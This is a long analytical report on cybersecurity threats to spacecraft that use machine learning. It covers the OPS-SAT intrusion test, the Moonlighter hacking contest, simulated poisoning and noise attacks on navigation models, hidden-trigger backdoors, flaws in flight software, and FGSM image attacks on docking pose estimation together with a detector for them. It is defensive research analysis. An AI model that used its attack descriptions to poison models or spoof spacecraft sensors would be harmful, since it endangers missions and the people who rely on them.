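The Swiss security company CYSEC, which organises the Paris conference, devised the test with ESA and Thales. According to CYSEC's *World's first in-orbit cybersecurity demonstration at CYSAT* (2023), the test was mainly meant to teach space engineers how hackers think and what damage they could do.

The researchers started with standard access rights. According to ESA (2023), they uploaded software that looked harmless but introduced a weakness, and later exploited it to get into the control layer. From there they replaced a camera image and rotated the satellite. A cryptographic check on telecommands would not have stopped them, because they had permission to put software on board. ESA knew the plan, so the test provides little evidence about whether its usual checks would have caught the uploaded software.

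In its press release, reprinted in full in ASDNews' *Thales Seizes Control of ESA Demo Satellite in 1st Cybersecurity Exercise*, Thales also claims that the team masked chosen areas in the satellite's pictures and hid its activities from ESA. ESA was supervising the test, so the team can't really have deceived it. Thales presumably means that the intrusion would not have shown up in ESA's normal monitoring, but the release doesn't specify which monitoring the team evaded or for how long, so the claim is weak evidence of how well a real intruder could hide.

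"Seizes control" is also too strong. Savage's *Thales seizes control of satellite in cyber-security exercise* likewise reported that Thales could directly control the satellite, but ESA and the Thales release state that ESA kept control throughout. The release describes the captured system as the one that manages the payload's positioning, attitude control and camera. The team therefore seems to have turned the satellite with equipment that ESA already let experimenters use, and neither account claims that the team took over the bus.

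According to ESA, the team rehearsed on a copy of the satellite and then attacked the satellite itself. Thales (2023) is less clear, because it also wrote of a "test bench to simulate attempts" at taking control, which might suggest that everything happened on the ground.

### If the satellite acts on the picture

On OPS-SAT, a false picture did no immediate harm. People on the ground could examine it and compare it with one from another satellite. CogniSAT-6, by contrast, used one picture to decide where to point its camera next, so an intruder who replaced the picture on such a satellite would choose its next action. CogniSAT-6 would waste a photograph, but a spacecraft that steers by its camera might fire its thrusters in response to a false picture.

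Replacing the picture is also easier in one respect than an evasion attack, because it doesn't require a weakness in the model. An intruder who controls the image file can supply an ordinary picture of somewhere else. Even a model that analyzes every picture correctly will then give the wrong answer about what is in front of the camera, so making the model more robust doesn't help.

Masking part of a picture matters more when the satellite sends down conclusions instead of photographs. ESA's small satellite Φsat-2 carries AI applications that select images and detect ships, wildfires and marine pollution, according to ESA's *Φsat-2 begins science phase for AI Earth images* (2025). If an intruder erased a ship before such an application examined the picture, the application would correctly report that the picture contained no ship. If the satellite then discarded the picture, analysts on the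 ground would have nothing left to check.

Turning a satellite can cut its solar power or point its antenna away from Earth, whether or not the satellite is autonomous. An autonomous satellite may also carry on with its plan while facing the wrong way. An engine burn of the right length at the right time will then still produce the wrong orbit. Good software checks the direction first, but Hitomi's software checked it against its own wrong estimate.

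Operators would have had little chance to step in. ESA's *OPS-SAT Space Lab flight opportunity for space cybersecurity services* gives experimenters' real-time access as four sessions a day of about five minutes each. That leaves 1,420 minutes without contact, divided into four gaps, so at least one gap a day must last

1,420 ÷ 4 = 355 minutes,

or almost six hours. A satellite that acted within 90 seconds of taking a picture, as CogniSAT-6 did, could complete more than 200 such cycles in that time.

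### Why ESA could recover the satellite

ESA had the great advantage of knowing beforehand what the team would do. The team first tested its software and procedures on an identical copy of the satellite at ESA's control centre to make sure they could not cause permanent damage. In orbit, the team changed only volatile memory, which loses its contents on a reset. ESA reset the memory afterwards and returned the satellite to a known state. OPS-SAT was suited to the test because its designers had expected experiments to go wrong. Operators could always reset it to a safe state, and a built-in health monitor was meant to keep it from becoming unrecoverable.

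Ordinary missions get no advance warning of an attack and cannot count on the attacker to leave permanent storage alone. An intruder who wanted to keep access would try to change the stored software so that a reset would load the altered version.

The other protections are more common. Many large missions keep a copy of the satellite or a good simulator on the ground, though a small operator may not be able to afford one. In a real attack, it would help engineers diagnose the problem and rehearse the repair, but only after they had noticed that something was wrong. Most satellites also have some form of reset, safe mode and health monitoring, but engineers usually design these to handle broken parts and radiation errors. A malicious program written to survive a reset is harder to deal with.

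The recovery was therefore a fair test of OPS-SAT's reset, but against a cooperating intruder. ESA says it has since closed the route that the Thales team used. *Didelot Maurice-Michel Hacked a Satellite* describes other vulnerabilities in OPS-SAT that this security researcher found through a CYSEC contest and that ESA had fixed earlier.

### How well satellites separate applications from control

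ESA's recovery also relied on the bus remaining trustworthy while outsiders controlled the payload. In *Space Odyssey*, Willbold, Schloegel, Vögele and colleagues (2023) examined the separation between bus and payload in the flight software of three small satellites, including OPS-SAT, and found 13 vulnerabilities. In laboratory tests on rebuilt hardware for one satellite and an emulator for another, they showed that an attacker could run any program on the main computer. They did not attack any satellite in orbit.

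OPS-SAT had separate computers for its bus and payload, but the bus computer didn't distinguish between commands from the payload and commands from the protected radio link. Either source could send it commands that replaced its software. An intruder with full control of the payload computer could then have taken over the bus, which was supposed to be able to take control back. The Thales team did not report doing this. If the analysis is right, OPS-SAT's final safeguard was weaker than ESA's description of the satellite suggests.

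Of the other two satellites, the one-kilogram Estonian ESTCube-1, which went out of service in 2015, had no separate payload computer, so there was no separation to test. The other, Flying Laptop, is a larger satellite that the University of Stuttgart launched in 2017. Willbold and colleagues found no connection through which its payload could command the bus, though they could only read its code, not run it. Flying Laptop had other weaknesses, but it is an example of a working satellite whose designers kept the payload and bus separate.

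Three satellites whose owners agreed to hand over their software are not a representative sample. The researchers also surveyed 19 professionals, who answered for 17 satellites. Respondents reported measures to stop outsiders taking control of nine satellites, reported none for three, and didn't know or wouldn't say for the other five. Only two respondents reported penetration testing, in which specialists try to break in as an attacker would. The survey was small, covered only Europe and was done before spring 2023, so it is a poor guide to the share of satellites that are vulnerable today. But it makes it unlikely that OPS-SAT was the only one with such problems.

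### The American contest in orbit

In August 2023, the US Space Force and the Air Force Research Laboratory let contestants in the Hack-A-Sat contest attack the organizers' own satellite, Moonlighter. Five teams, chosen from more than 700, competed in the final in Las Vegas. Breaking Defense (2023) reports that the Italian team mHACKeroni won, and that earlier contests had used simulated satellites on the ground.

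One task was to get past Moonlighter's restrictions on photographing certain regions of the Earth and download the picture. Another was to make the satellite report a false position, according to IT Brew's *Hackers compete to break into the Space Force's Moonlighter satellite* (2023). The photography task is especially relevant to autonomy because people often propose onboard limits as a safeguard for software that makes its own decisions. Such a limit protects a satellite only if neither the software it restrains nor an intruder in that software can change it.

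Moonlighter was an easier target than a working satellite should be. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Hack-A-Sat's Moonlighter satellite deploys to low earth orbit* describes it as designed to be hacked. Its builders gave it no propulsion as a safety measure, so a false position could not make it fire an engine, as had happened with DART. The contest showed that outsiders can practise such attacks on real hardware in orbit, through its contact windows, but it did not measure how hard it would be to attack a satellite whose owner was trying to keep them out.

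### Is OPS-SAT still unusual?

ESA identified two limits on what the Thales test proved. The team had advance information about OPS-SAT's inner workings and could practise on the ground copy. Outsiders could also run software on the satellite, and ESA said that "No other ESA satellite operates in this way."

Inside information made the work quicker. But Willbold and colleagues argue that designers should assume attackers know their satellite in detail, because many small satellites now share commercial parts and openly published code. Secrecy is a sensible extra obstacle, but it doesn't justify leaving a known weakness unfixed.

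ESA's statement about its other satellites was fair in May 2023 but is now dated. Φsat-2 launched in August 2024. Two of its six AI applications came from competition winners, and ESA's *Φsat-2 gets two new AI apps* explains that the winners could refine theirs during the mission. Open Cosmos, the company that launched the satellite, says people on Earth can install, update and operate the applications remotely. ESA chose all six applications, and they process images, so an intruder in one of them would still need a way to reach the satellite's controls. In *The ESA Φsat-2 mission*, Albani, Melega and Longepe (2026) expected operations to end in early 2026.

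ESA's closest successor to OPS-SAT is CyberCUBE, a small satellite for security experiments. GMV's *CyberCUBE, ESA's mission to strengthen the cybersecurity of space systems* (2026) announced its launch on 7 July 2026. ESA's *Call for Ideas* invited outside specialists to propose experiments for the satellite. ESA has also planned OPS-SAT VOLT, which will test optical and quantum communication and spend half its time on outside experiments. OPS-SAT is no longer unique even within ESA, although CyberCUBE, like OPS-SAT, is meant for risky experiments.

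Commercial companies may make it routine for satellites to run outside software. An *orbital data centre* is one or more satellites carrying computers that do work for people on Earth. The American start-up Starcloud launched an Nvidia H100, a powerful AI chip, in November 2025 and trained a small AI model in orbit, according to Scripps News' *Could AI data centers run in space?*. China launched Supercomputing-1, which processes its own pictures of the Earth, on 20 September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China puts AI compute into orbit with Supercomputing-1 satellite*. On 1 October, Google launched a satellite with four of its AI chips to answer simple queries, though heat limits the chips to running for 15 minutes at a time, according to WXXI News' *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (2026).

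These are early hardware tests, and the companies appear to be running software they chose themselves. Far larger projects are planned. On 25 November 2026 the US communications regulator, the FCC, authorised SpaceX to launch up to a million data-centre satellites under the name Starmind. SpaceX has until November 2033 to get the first one working, so the million is an upper limit and a poor guide to how many will fly. The Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026) reports that opponents, including Amazon's Kuiper Systems and Viasat, had objected mainly to the risk of collisions and debris. New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* lists conditions on orbits, radio frequencies, debris and deadlines, but none on cybersecurity.

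*Cyber Attacks in Orbit?* (Host, 2026) lists payload hijacking and privilege escalation (gaining more access than the owner granted) among the risks to orbital data centres. The article also promotes a security conference and cites no attack on an orbital data centre. The OPS-SAT test is better evidence that the risk is real, because the Thales team gained more access to an orbiting satellite than it was supposed to have.

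How far that result applies to orbital data centres depends on what customers will be allowed to run and which of the satellite's systems the payload can reach. Customers will bring their own programs if companies sell orbital computing as they sell it on the ground. But ESA let OPS-SAT's payload steer the satellite because the mission was meant to test control software. A data centre doesn't need to steer the satellite, so its designers could leave out the command link, as Flying Laptop's designers did.

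Complete separation would be harder because the computers share the satellite's power and cooling. Each Starmind satellite is supposed to generate up to 250 kilowatts and keep its radiators edge-on to the Sun. A customer's program could change the demand for power and cooling by working the chips harder, without breaking into any control software. The bus would therefore need its own limits on how much power the payload may draw and how much heat it may produce, and no customer's program should be able to alter them.

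## The Cornell simulations of attacks on learned navigation

The Thales team replaced a picture aboard OPS-SAT, but no learned model was using it to steer. *Adversarial Machine Learning Threats to Spacecraft* (Thummala, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) describes simulated attacks on two learned models. One predicted changes in a landing rocket's velocity, and the other identified craters. Three of the four researchers were at Cornell University. Earlier teams had fooled models that detect clouds or work out a spacecraft's position from pictures, but they tested those models without any flight software. The Cornell team ran its attacks alongside software that NASA uses on real missions.

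### The test bed

NASA's Core Flight System (cFS) is a free framework for flight software. It handles jobs that most spacecraft have in common, such as processing commands and storing data, so that a mission's engineers can concentrate on what is particular to theirs. The Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter is among the spacecraft that use it. Programs in cFS exchange messages over a *software bus*, a shared channel on which a camera program can publish a picture for a navigation program to collect. (This is unrelated to the satellite bus.)

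The researchers combined cFS with OnAIR (On-board Artificial Intelligence Research), a NASA platform that connects experimental AI programs to the flight software. The test bed could show whether malicious code can reach a model from within flight software, but OnAIR provides no real telemetry or spacecraft control algorithms. The study reports how inaccurate the models became, but not how a lander would have used their outputs.

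### Six factors that shape an attack

Thummala and colleagues also list six factors that decide which attacks a spacecraft invites.

| Factor | What it means for an attacker |
|---|---|
| Mission | A rocket that lands on a ship by camera invites false markings on the deck. Stealing its training data would not disturb the landing. |
| Limited power and computing | Small, fast models may be easier to fool, and needless computation can drain the battery. |
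| How and where the model learns | Training on the ground exposes the developer's computers. Training in orbit exposes the satellite's own data and settings. |
| Storage | Solid-state drives hold whole models and accept frequent changes. Smaller memory chips may hold a threshold, where one altered number matters. |
| Access to the command system | An attacker who can send commands or replace files can corrupt or delete the model outright. |
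| Exposure of the model | The attacker may know the model's internals, see only its inputs and outputs, or practise on a similar model. |

The list gives designers useful questions, but it is based on reasoning rather than recorded attacks, and it does not show how to weigh one factor against another. Command access seems to matter more than most of the other factors. The researchers expect an attacker who has it to prefer crude sabotage to subtle manipulation of a model, yet both of their experiments assume nearly as much access.

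### A velocity predictor with a sabotaged learning rate

New Shepard is a reusable rocket that makes short trips to space and lands upright without a pilot. It carried NASA landing sensors on two flights, and the researchers used the data from the first. They trained their own model, rather than using one from New Shepard, to predict one component of the rocket's change in velocity from other velocity changes and angles.

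They trained it by *stochastic gradient descent*. The program makes a prediction, compares it with the right answer, adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the error, and moves on to the next example. The update rule is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇J(θₜ, xₜ, yₜ).

Here θ stands for the parameters, xₜ for the measurements at step t and yₜ for the right answer. J measures the error, and its gradient ∇J points in the direction that increases the error fastest, so subtracting it moves the parameters the opposite way. The *learning rate* η sets how far they move.

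A model with a single parameter shows why the learning rate matters. Suppose the error is J = ½λθ², which is smallest when θ is 0. Its gradient is λθ, so each step gives

new θ = θ − ηλθ = (1 − ηλ)θ.

With λ = 4 and a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies θ by 0.6, and after ten steps less than 1% of the original error remains. With a learning rate of 0.9, each step multiplies θ by −2.6, so θ overshoots its correct value of zero and lands farther away on the other side. After ten steps, it is about 14,000 times as far from zero as when it started. In this example, the error shrinks only if the learning rate is below 0.5.

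The researchers imagined an attacker who had broken into the ground segment and could rewrite the spacecraft's storage. The attacker's malware raised the learning rate to between 0.5 and 0.9 and retrained the model. This counts as data poisoning in the broad sense because it corrupts the training process, although it left the flight data intact. The researchers measured the damage by mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between predicted and true values.

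| Learning rate | Program | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Untampered | About 0 |
| 0.05 | Untampered | 3 × 10²² |
| 0.1 | Untampered | 1.28 × 10²⁴ |
| 0.5 | Untampered | 3.46 × 10²⁴ |
| 0.62 | Tampered | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 0.80 | Tampered | 7.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 0.85 | Tampered | 5.9 × 10²⁵ |
| 0.90 | Tampered | 8.8 × 10²⁵ |

Even without tampering, the program was useless at a learning rate of 0.05, and 0.001 was the only rate in the table that worked. The malware changed only the learning rate, so the tampered rows continue the untampered ones. Thummala and colleagues demonstrated that malware in a cFS simulation can change a training setting and restart training, and that training with a very bad setting fails. This is narrower than their conclusion that the attack totally compromised the spacecraft's navigation.

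A failure this large would also be easy to catch. The typical error is the square root of 8.8 × 10²⁵, or about 9.4 trillion. If the unit were metres per second, that would be about 30,000 times the speed of light. A program that checked a few of a new model's predictions against known answers before accepting it would reject this one immediately. An attacker who can rewrite the storage might also disable that check, but could then replace the navigation software too, and would have little need to change the learning rate.

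A small error, like the one in DART's speed reading, would be more dangerous. A careful attacker would want a model that was slightly wrong but still passed its tests, and the Cornell team did not try to produce one.

### Noise in the Perseverance landing pictures

For the second experiment, the researchers used frames from NASA's video of the Perseverance rover landing on Mars in 2021, from the period when the rover's landing system was working out where to touch down. They ran the frames through a model trained to recognise craters. Their malware added noise to each frame before it reached the model but did not change the model, so this was an evasion attack.

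The malware used *Poisson noise*, the random variation that occurs when a camera counts particles of light. It replaced each pixel with a random number whose average was the pixel's original brightness. The typical variation is the square root of that average, so a pixel of brightness 100 varies by about 10, or 10%, while a darker pixel of brightness 25 varies by about 5, or 20%.

Before the attack, the model marked unsafe landing spots with more than 50% confidence, but afterwards it could not identify the craters. The study shows example pictures but does not report how many craters the model found and missed, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

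It is also hard to tell whether the attack was strong or the model was weak. A person can still easily recognise a crater with 10% variation, and any camera produces some noise of this kind. But if the program had first rescaled brightness to between 0 and 1, as many image models require, the same formula would have ruined the picture, because Poisson noise produces only whole numbers. Thummala and colleagues don't state which scale they used. They chose random noise for its simplicity and point out that attackers could instead calculate changes too slight for a person to notice, but they did not test such changes.

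The crater model was a stand-in for Perseverance's landing system, which compared pictures from its own camera with a map made from orbit. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether anyone could have misled Perseverance.

To carry out this attack on a real mission, an intruder would have to hide a program on the software bus, between the camera and the model. The OPS-SAT test makes such access plausible, at least on a satellite that runs outsiders' software. But an intruder with that access could replace the picture, as the Thales team did, and would not need to exploit a weakness in the model. Such weaknesses matter more when the attacker is outside the spacecraft and can change only what is in front of its camera.

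The noise attack has an advantage over the sabotaged learning rate because the noise needs to work for only a few minutes, while a spoiled model has to go unnoticed from the retraining until the landing. The noise would also leave the model's file unaltered, so checking the file beforehand would not reveal the attack.

### Training in orbit

Most spacecraft that carry learned models use ones trained on the ground. In 2024 the Cornell team expected onboard training to become standard over the coming decades. A few satellites had already done it, including OPS-SAT, which retrained a model on data it had gathered in flight.

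In a more ambitious test in August 2025, described in *Learning in Orbit*, Lupu, Grauer and colleagues (2026) trained a model aboard a small satellite to find the Moon in thermal images, then let the satellite use the model to turn towards the Moon. People on the ground had marked the Moon in 40 images and sent the labels up to the satellite, where training took about 13 minutes.

The satellite overshot the Moon in its early attempts. The team had accidentally set the *control gain*, which determines how strongly the satellite responds to an error, to 2. When the Moon was 10 pixels left of centre, the software commanded a turn of 20 pixels, which would leave the Moon 10 pixels to the right. The arithmetic is the same as for the learning rate:

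new pointing error = (1 − gain) × old pointing error.

With a gain of 2, the error changes sign and never shrinks, and delays in processing the pictures can make it grow. The team reduced the gain to 1 and then to 0.5. The average error in the first three minutes of a run fell from 580 pixels on 9 January 2026 to 7 pixels on 26 January. The team had also doubled the rate at which the software processed pictures, so the lower gain doesn't account for all of the improvement.

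This was an accident, caused by a mistake in an ordinary control setting, not in the learned model. It did no harm because the satellite had no engine, the runs were short, and people could study each one before starting the next. Because it happened in orbit, it is still better evidence than the Cornell simulation that one wrong multiplier can disrupt a spacecraft that steers by a learned model.

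Sending labels instead of a finished model cut the transmission from 6.5 megabytes to 172 kilobytes. But the finished model then exists only on the satellite, so engineers cannot test it on the ground unless they download it. Someone who altered the labels would poison the training without handling the model. The team set aside a fifth of its pictures, about eight, for testing. That would be enough to expose a model that failed completely, but probably not one that failed only when a particular pattern appeared.

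Lupu and colleagues relied on several limits outside the model. The satellite's main computer controlled the power to the experimental computer and typically left it on for less than an hour. In safe mode the experiment lost power. The main computer also kept a read-only copy of its basic software that it could always return to. The team designed these limits for faults and did not test them against an intruder, but the limits do not depend on the model being right.

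### Shared training and shared software

Satellites can also train a model together. In *federated learning*, each satellite trains on its own data and shares only the resulting changes to the model, which saves it from sending all its pictures. Thummala and colleagues warn that one compromised satellite could pass a poisoned contribution to the others. They did not simulate this, but simple averaging shows the danger. Suppose 100 satellites each propose a value for the same parameter and the fleet adopts the average. If 99 propose 0.5 and the compromised one proposes 50.5, the result is

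(99 × 0.5 + 50.5) ÷ 100 = 1.

One satellite has doubled the value for the whole fleet. Using the median instead of the mean would keep it at 0.5. An attacker who made small changes over many rounds would be harder to stop.

A fleet of identical satellites has a similar problem even without shared training. In a 2025 report produced with the US Department of Homeland Security, the Aerospace Corporation, an American non-profit research organisation, warned that one successful attack could spread across a constellation whose satellites all have the same protections. Varying the protections would limit the spread but make the satellites harder to connect and their encryption keys harder to manage.

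The same concern applies to unrelated missions that share flight software. Spacecraft software used to be largely custom-made, so an attack on one mission was unlikely to work on another. More than 40 NASA missions have now used cFS. In *Trust Without Boundaries*, Vanlyssel, Roman and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when one program within cFS turns malicious. They found that cFS starts the programs on its list without verifying where they came from and runs them all in the same memory. A program that receives a message cannot reliably identify which program sent it.

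They then added a malicious program to a NASA spacecraft simulator. Using only functions that cFS offers to every program, it shut down another program, sent a valid command to a device unrelated to its function, and issued reports under another program's name. It also resumed running after a reset. All 18 of the simulator's working components, including OnAIR, were exposed to at least one of the five attacks the team tried.

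Four other open-source frameworks had similar gaps, although two of them keep programs better separated. The researchers assessed these four from documentation and selected code, without attacking them. They also assumed that the malicious program was already on board, so their results concern how far an intrusion could spread in this software, not how likely one is. A particular mission may have added its own protections.

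The findings make the Cornell noise attack more plausible, because one compromised program could interfere with others on the same computer. But none of the five attacks altered a picture on its way to a model. The findings also suggest that an intruder has less reason to attack the model, since a program that can command a device directly doesn't need to do so through a model.

### Why an attacker might still choose the model

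One reason is stealth, since an engine command that nobody on the ground can explain will start an investigation, while a model that misjudges a few pictures just looks like it needs better training. This advantage is smaller on cFS, because Vanlyssel and colleagues found that the available records did not reliably show which program had sent a command. Operators could still see that the device had responded, however.

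Delay is probably the stronger reason. An attacker can train a model to behave normally until it receives a particular *trigger*, such as a pattern in a picture. The model might then pass its tests, work properly for months and fail during a landing, when a fault can cause harm within minutes. The attacker could have lost access long before then. Hitomi's wrong thruster settings lay dormant similarly, though by accident. An ordinary command can also run after a delay, but engineers can list the commands a spacecraft has stored, whereas a neural network contains no line of code that describes its trigger.

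The attacker may also have no command access. Someone at a company that supplies training images cannot send a telecommand, but if that person poisons the images, the operator will upload the resulting model with valid cryptographic authentication.

SPARTA, a public catalogue of ways to attack space systems, now describes this route. Its entry *Modify On-Board Values* (The Aerospace Corporation, 2022, revised in March 2026) covers hidden triggers and poisoned models that operators upload as routine updates. It recommends checking training data for suspicious examples, testing models repeatedly for changes in behaviour, and keeping trusted versions to return to. Repeated testing would easily catch the Cornell team's broken velocity predictor, but a hidden trigger would be much harder to catch because the tests would have to include it.

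The Aerospace Corporation's *On-Board Values Obfuscation* (2022) describes an attacker poisoning the training of a learned intrusion detector so that it treats the attacker's behaviour as normal. SPARTA's highest risk score for this technique is 18, compared with 14 for poisoning in general, though it labels these scores "notional". An attacker who already has access and wants to keep it would understandably prioritise disabling the detector.

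Thummala and colleagues criticised SPARTA for treating attacks on AI only as a way of avoiding detection, and for not separating training on the ground from training in orbit. The first criticism was probably too broad even at the time, since SPARTA's general entry on poisoning is dated October 2022. The second is still partly right, because both entries describe models that people train and then upload, which doesn't fit a satellite that receives labels and trains the model itself.

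The Aerospace Corporation describes SPARTA as documenting the "art of the possible", so a technique's inclusion is not evidence that anyone has used it. *Rethinking Satellite Cybersecurity*, by Peled, Aizikovich and colleagues, compiles more than 200 publicly reported incidents involving satellites from 1962 to 2026. It classifies attacks on machine learning as "emerging and prospective" threats, separate from the confirmed types of incident.

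In its 2025 report, the Aerospace Corporation called for specialists to try SPARTA's techniques on spacecraft software and hardware and find out whether the attack sequences would affect a mission as expected. For learned navigation, that would mean giving engineers a poisoned model without telling them it was poisoned, letting them run their normal acceptance tests, and then using the model to land a simulated spacecraft.

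## Deceiving the camera of a spacecraft that docks by AI

In a project with ESA, Nabil Aouf's group at City St George's, University of London, went further than the Cornell team by testing how a neural network's errors affected a spacecraft's movements. In a simulation, the group altered images from the camera of a spacecraft approaching a satellite, used the network to estimate the spacecraft's position from them, and recorded where the spacecraft ended up. The group also built a second model to detect the attack.

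### From the picture to the thrusters

Companies and space agencies want to inspect, refuel and repair satellites in orbit. The visiting spacecraft, or *chaser*, needs to know the target's *pose*, meaning the target's position and orientation relative to the chaser. A camera is useful for this because it works even when the target sends no data about itself.

A picture doesn't show distance directly, but a satellite of known size looks smaller the farther away it is. If a camera's focal length equals 1,000 pixels, a satellite 4 metres wide that spans 100 pixels is at a distance of

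1,000 × 4 ÷ 100 = 40 metres.

If an altered picture made the satellite seem to span only 80 pixels, the same sum would give 50 metres.

Older software finds known points on the target, such as corners, and calculates which pose would put them where they appear in the image. A neural network learns to estimate the pose from the image without anyone choosing the points. Engineers usually train it on the ground with images generated from a computer model of the target and then upload it to the chaser, according to *NeRF-based Visualization of 3D Cues Supporting Data-Driven Spacecraft Pose Estimation* (2025).

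In *Robust adversarial attacks detection for deep learning based relative pose estimation*, Wang, Aouf and colleagues (2025) trained their network this way on Jason-1, an ocean-monitoring satellite. They generated 13 approaches of 2,500 pictures each, from 60 metres away to 10. The network turns each picture into nine numbers, three for position and six for rotation. On pictures held back from training, its average error was about 0.49 metres and 0.68 degrees.

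A controller then converts the estimate into thrust. *AI-Augmented Model Predictive Control for Safe and Adaptive Rendezvous and Proximity Operations* (Sportelli, Barr and colleagues, 2026) describes a common type. At each update, the controller takes the chaser's position and speed relative to the target, predicts several steps ahead, and looks for the thrusts that best close the gap within its limits on acceleration and separation. It carries out only the first step, then repeats the process with fresh data.

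This constant correction copes well with random errors. It doesn't help when the estimate is consistently wrong in one direction, because the controller then steers accurately to the wrong place. If a chaser should stop 10 metres from its target and the network overestimates the distance by 5 metres, the chaser will stop at 5 metres. The separation limit won't prevent this if it relies on the same estimate, as DART's collision avoidance did. An underestimate of the same size is much less dangerous, since the chaser stops at 15 metres.

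### Changing every pixel a little

Aouf's group used an attack called the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM). Training uses the gradient of the error to improve a model's parameters, but FGSM leaves the parameters alone and uses a gradient to change the picture so that the error grows:

altered picture = original picture + ε × sign(gradient of the error).

The sign is +1 or −1 for each colour value in the picture, so every value moves up or down by the same amount, ε. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.05 changes each value by 5% of the full range.

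A simplified network shows why such small changes can matter. Each picture in the simulation contains about a million colour values. Suppose the network multiplied each value by either +0.0001 or −0.0001 metres and added up the results. An attacker who moved every value by 0.05 in the harmful direction would shift the estimated distance by

1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.0001 = 5 metres.

Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the estimate by about 5 millimetres. Real networks are more complicated, but this is why calculated changes are usually far more effective than random noise like that in the Cornell crater test.

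To use FGSM, however, an attacker needs the network's parameters and the true pose, though a similar network and a good guess at the pose might be enough.

Wang and colleagues tried attacks lasting 5, 10, 15 or 20 frames, starting at six distances from 60 to 10 metres, for a total of 24 combinations at each attack strength. They counted an attack as successful if the chaser failed to come within 1 metre of its goal, a point 10 metres from Jason-1.

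| Strength (ε) | Change in each value, out of 255 | Approaches that missed, out of 24 | Shortest attack that caused a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 128 | 13 | 5 frames, starting at 10 m |
| 0.3 | 77 | 13 | 10 frames, starting at 20 m or 10 m |
| 0.1 | 26 | 2 | 20 frames |
| 0.05 | 13 | 10 | 10 frames, starting at 20 m or 10 m |
| 0.01 | 3 | 0 | None |

Attacks close to the target generally needed fewer frames, probably because the chaser had less time to correct itself. The two strongest settings changed the picture enough for anyone looking at it to notice. The result for 0.05 is more worrying because the change is faint. Strangely, doubling the strength to 0.1 reduced the misses from ten to two. The paper gives one result for each combination, so chance may account for some of the pattern.

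A chaser counted as a miss whether it stopped 12 metres from Jason-1 or came much too close, so a miss was not necessarily a collision. The simulated chaser moved up to a metre per frame, so a 15-frame attack could cover 15 metres of the approach. At 30 frames a second, those frames would last half a second, and a chaser moving at 1 metre a second would cover only half a metre. As printed, the guidance formula also calculates the chaser's next position from the estimated position instead of the real one, so a wrong estimate could move the chaser instantly, whereas a real spacecraft has momentum and limited thrust. The simulation is good evidence that altered pictures can mislead this network, but weaker evidence about how many frames an attacker would need in orbit.

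Wang and colleagues believed they were the first to study such attacks on spacecraft pose estimation. *Resilient machine learning in space systems*, from a British research programme, addresses the same problem and lists a collision during docking as a possible result.

### Detecting an attack from an explanation

The group's detector examines how the first network arrived at its answer, using *SHAP values*, which adapt a method from game theory for dividing winnings fairly among players who contributed unequally. If the network's average estimate over ordinary pictures is 35 metres and its estimate for the current picture is 30, SHAP divides the difference of −5 metres among the features the network used, perhaps −4 for one and −1 for another. An altered picture may produce an unusual division even when the estimate looks plausible.

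Calculating SHAP values for a million colour values would take too long, so Wang and colleagues calculated them for the 1,000 numbers in a late layer of the network, once for each of its nine outputs. A second neural network takes these 9,000 values and classifies the picture as attacked or clean. They expect the smaller calculation to make the method fast enough for use in flight, but they give no timings for a spacecraft computer.

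In the paper, the second network works through the nine sets of SHAP values from a single picture and judges that picture alone. It therefore ignores a useful clue, that a real satellite cannot jump several metres between frames. The university's own account, Quadir's *Robustly detecting sneaky cyberattacks that might throw AI spacecraft off course*, misleadingly describes this network as comparing successive images over time.

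The project's page on Research Plus reports detection accuracy of 99.2% in simulation and 96.3% on "real-world test imagery". The preprint of the paper, by Wang, Aouf and colleagues (2023), breaks these figures down by strength. In simulation, accuracy was almost 100% for every strength except the weakest, where it averaged 97.7%. In the laboratory it fell to 98.4% at a strength of 0.05 and 90.4% at 0.01. (The plain averages of the preprint's tables are 99.5% and 97.8%, slightly better than the published ones, and the preprint doesn't explain the difference.)

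Reassuringly, the attacks hardest to detect in simulation were also the ones that never made the chaser miss. This may not hold outside the simulation, because weak attacks affected the position estimate more in the laboratory. The detector also had an advantage because it was trained and tested on FGSM attacks of the same strengths. An attacker who calculated the changes differently, or designed them to fool both networks at once, might do much better.

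For the laboratory test, a robot arm moved a camera towards a one-ninth-scale model of Jason-1. The photographs were real, but the group added the alterations digitally afterwards. The group also replaced the background with black, which removed some of the clutter that a camera in orbit would capture.

### What 96% means over a whole docking

In these tests, "accuracy" is the share of all frames that the detector classified correctly, attacked and clean together. The preprint doesn't give a separate rate of false alarms. For illustration, suppose the laboratory figure of 96.29% applies equally to both kinds of frame, so that the detector is wrong 3.71% of the time. In a docking of 2,500 frames, of which an attacker alters 100, it would produce on average

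100 × 0.0371 ≈ 4 missed attacks

and

2,400 × 0.0371 ≈ 89 false alarms.

It would also raise 96 correct alarms, so almost half of the 185 alarms would be false. In a docking without an attack, it would raise about 93 alarms, all false. Even at the better figure from the simulation, 99.21%, it would raise about 20.

A useless detector can also have high accuracy. One that never raised an alarm would be 96% accurate on the docking above, because 2,400 of its 2,500 frames are clean. It would have done badly in the group's own tests, where attacks probably affected more than half the frames. But nearly all real dockings would contain no attack, so an operator would most need to know the false-alarm rate.

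The four missed frames are less serious than they seem if the detector catches the frames around them. Deciding what the chaser should do at each alarm is harder, and ESA's *Explainable Secure Deep Learning Software for Spacecraft GNC Systems* (2024), the project's executive summary, acknowledges that the work did not examine this thoroughly. The detector is pointless if the chaser ignores its alarms, but aborting at the first one would make docking almost impossible.

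Responding in stages would make more sense. After one alarm, the chaser could discard that frame's estimate, rely briefly on its last trusted position and speed, and check the distance with another sensor. After three alarms in a row, it could hold its distance. If the alarms continued or the sensors disagreed, it could back away along a path engineers had checked beforehand and wait for people to decide.

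If false alarms occurred independently, three in a row would be rare:

0.0371³ × 2,498 ≈ 0.13 per docking,

or about one needless stop in every eight dockings. In practice they would be more frequent, because successive frames look alike and a patch of glare might fool the detector twenty times running. An attacker could also set off alarms deliberately to keep a chaser away from a satellite it was supposed to repair. That would still be better than a collision.

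### Getting the alteration in front of the camera

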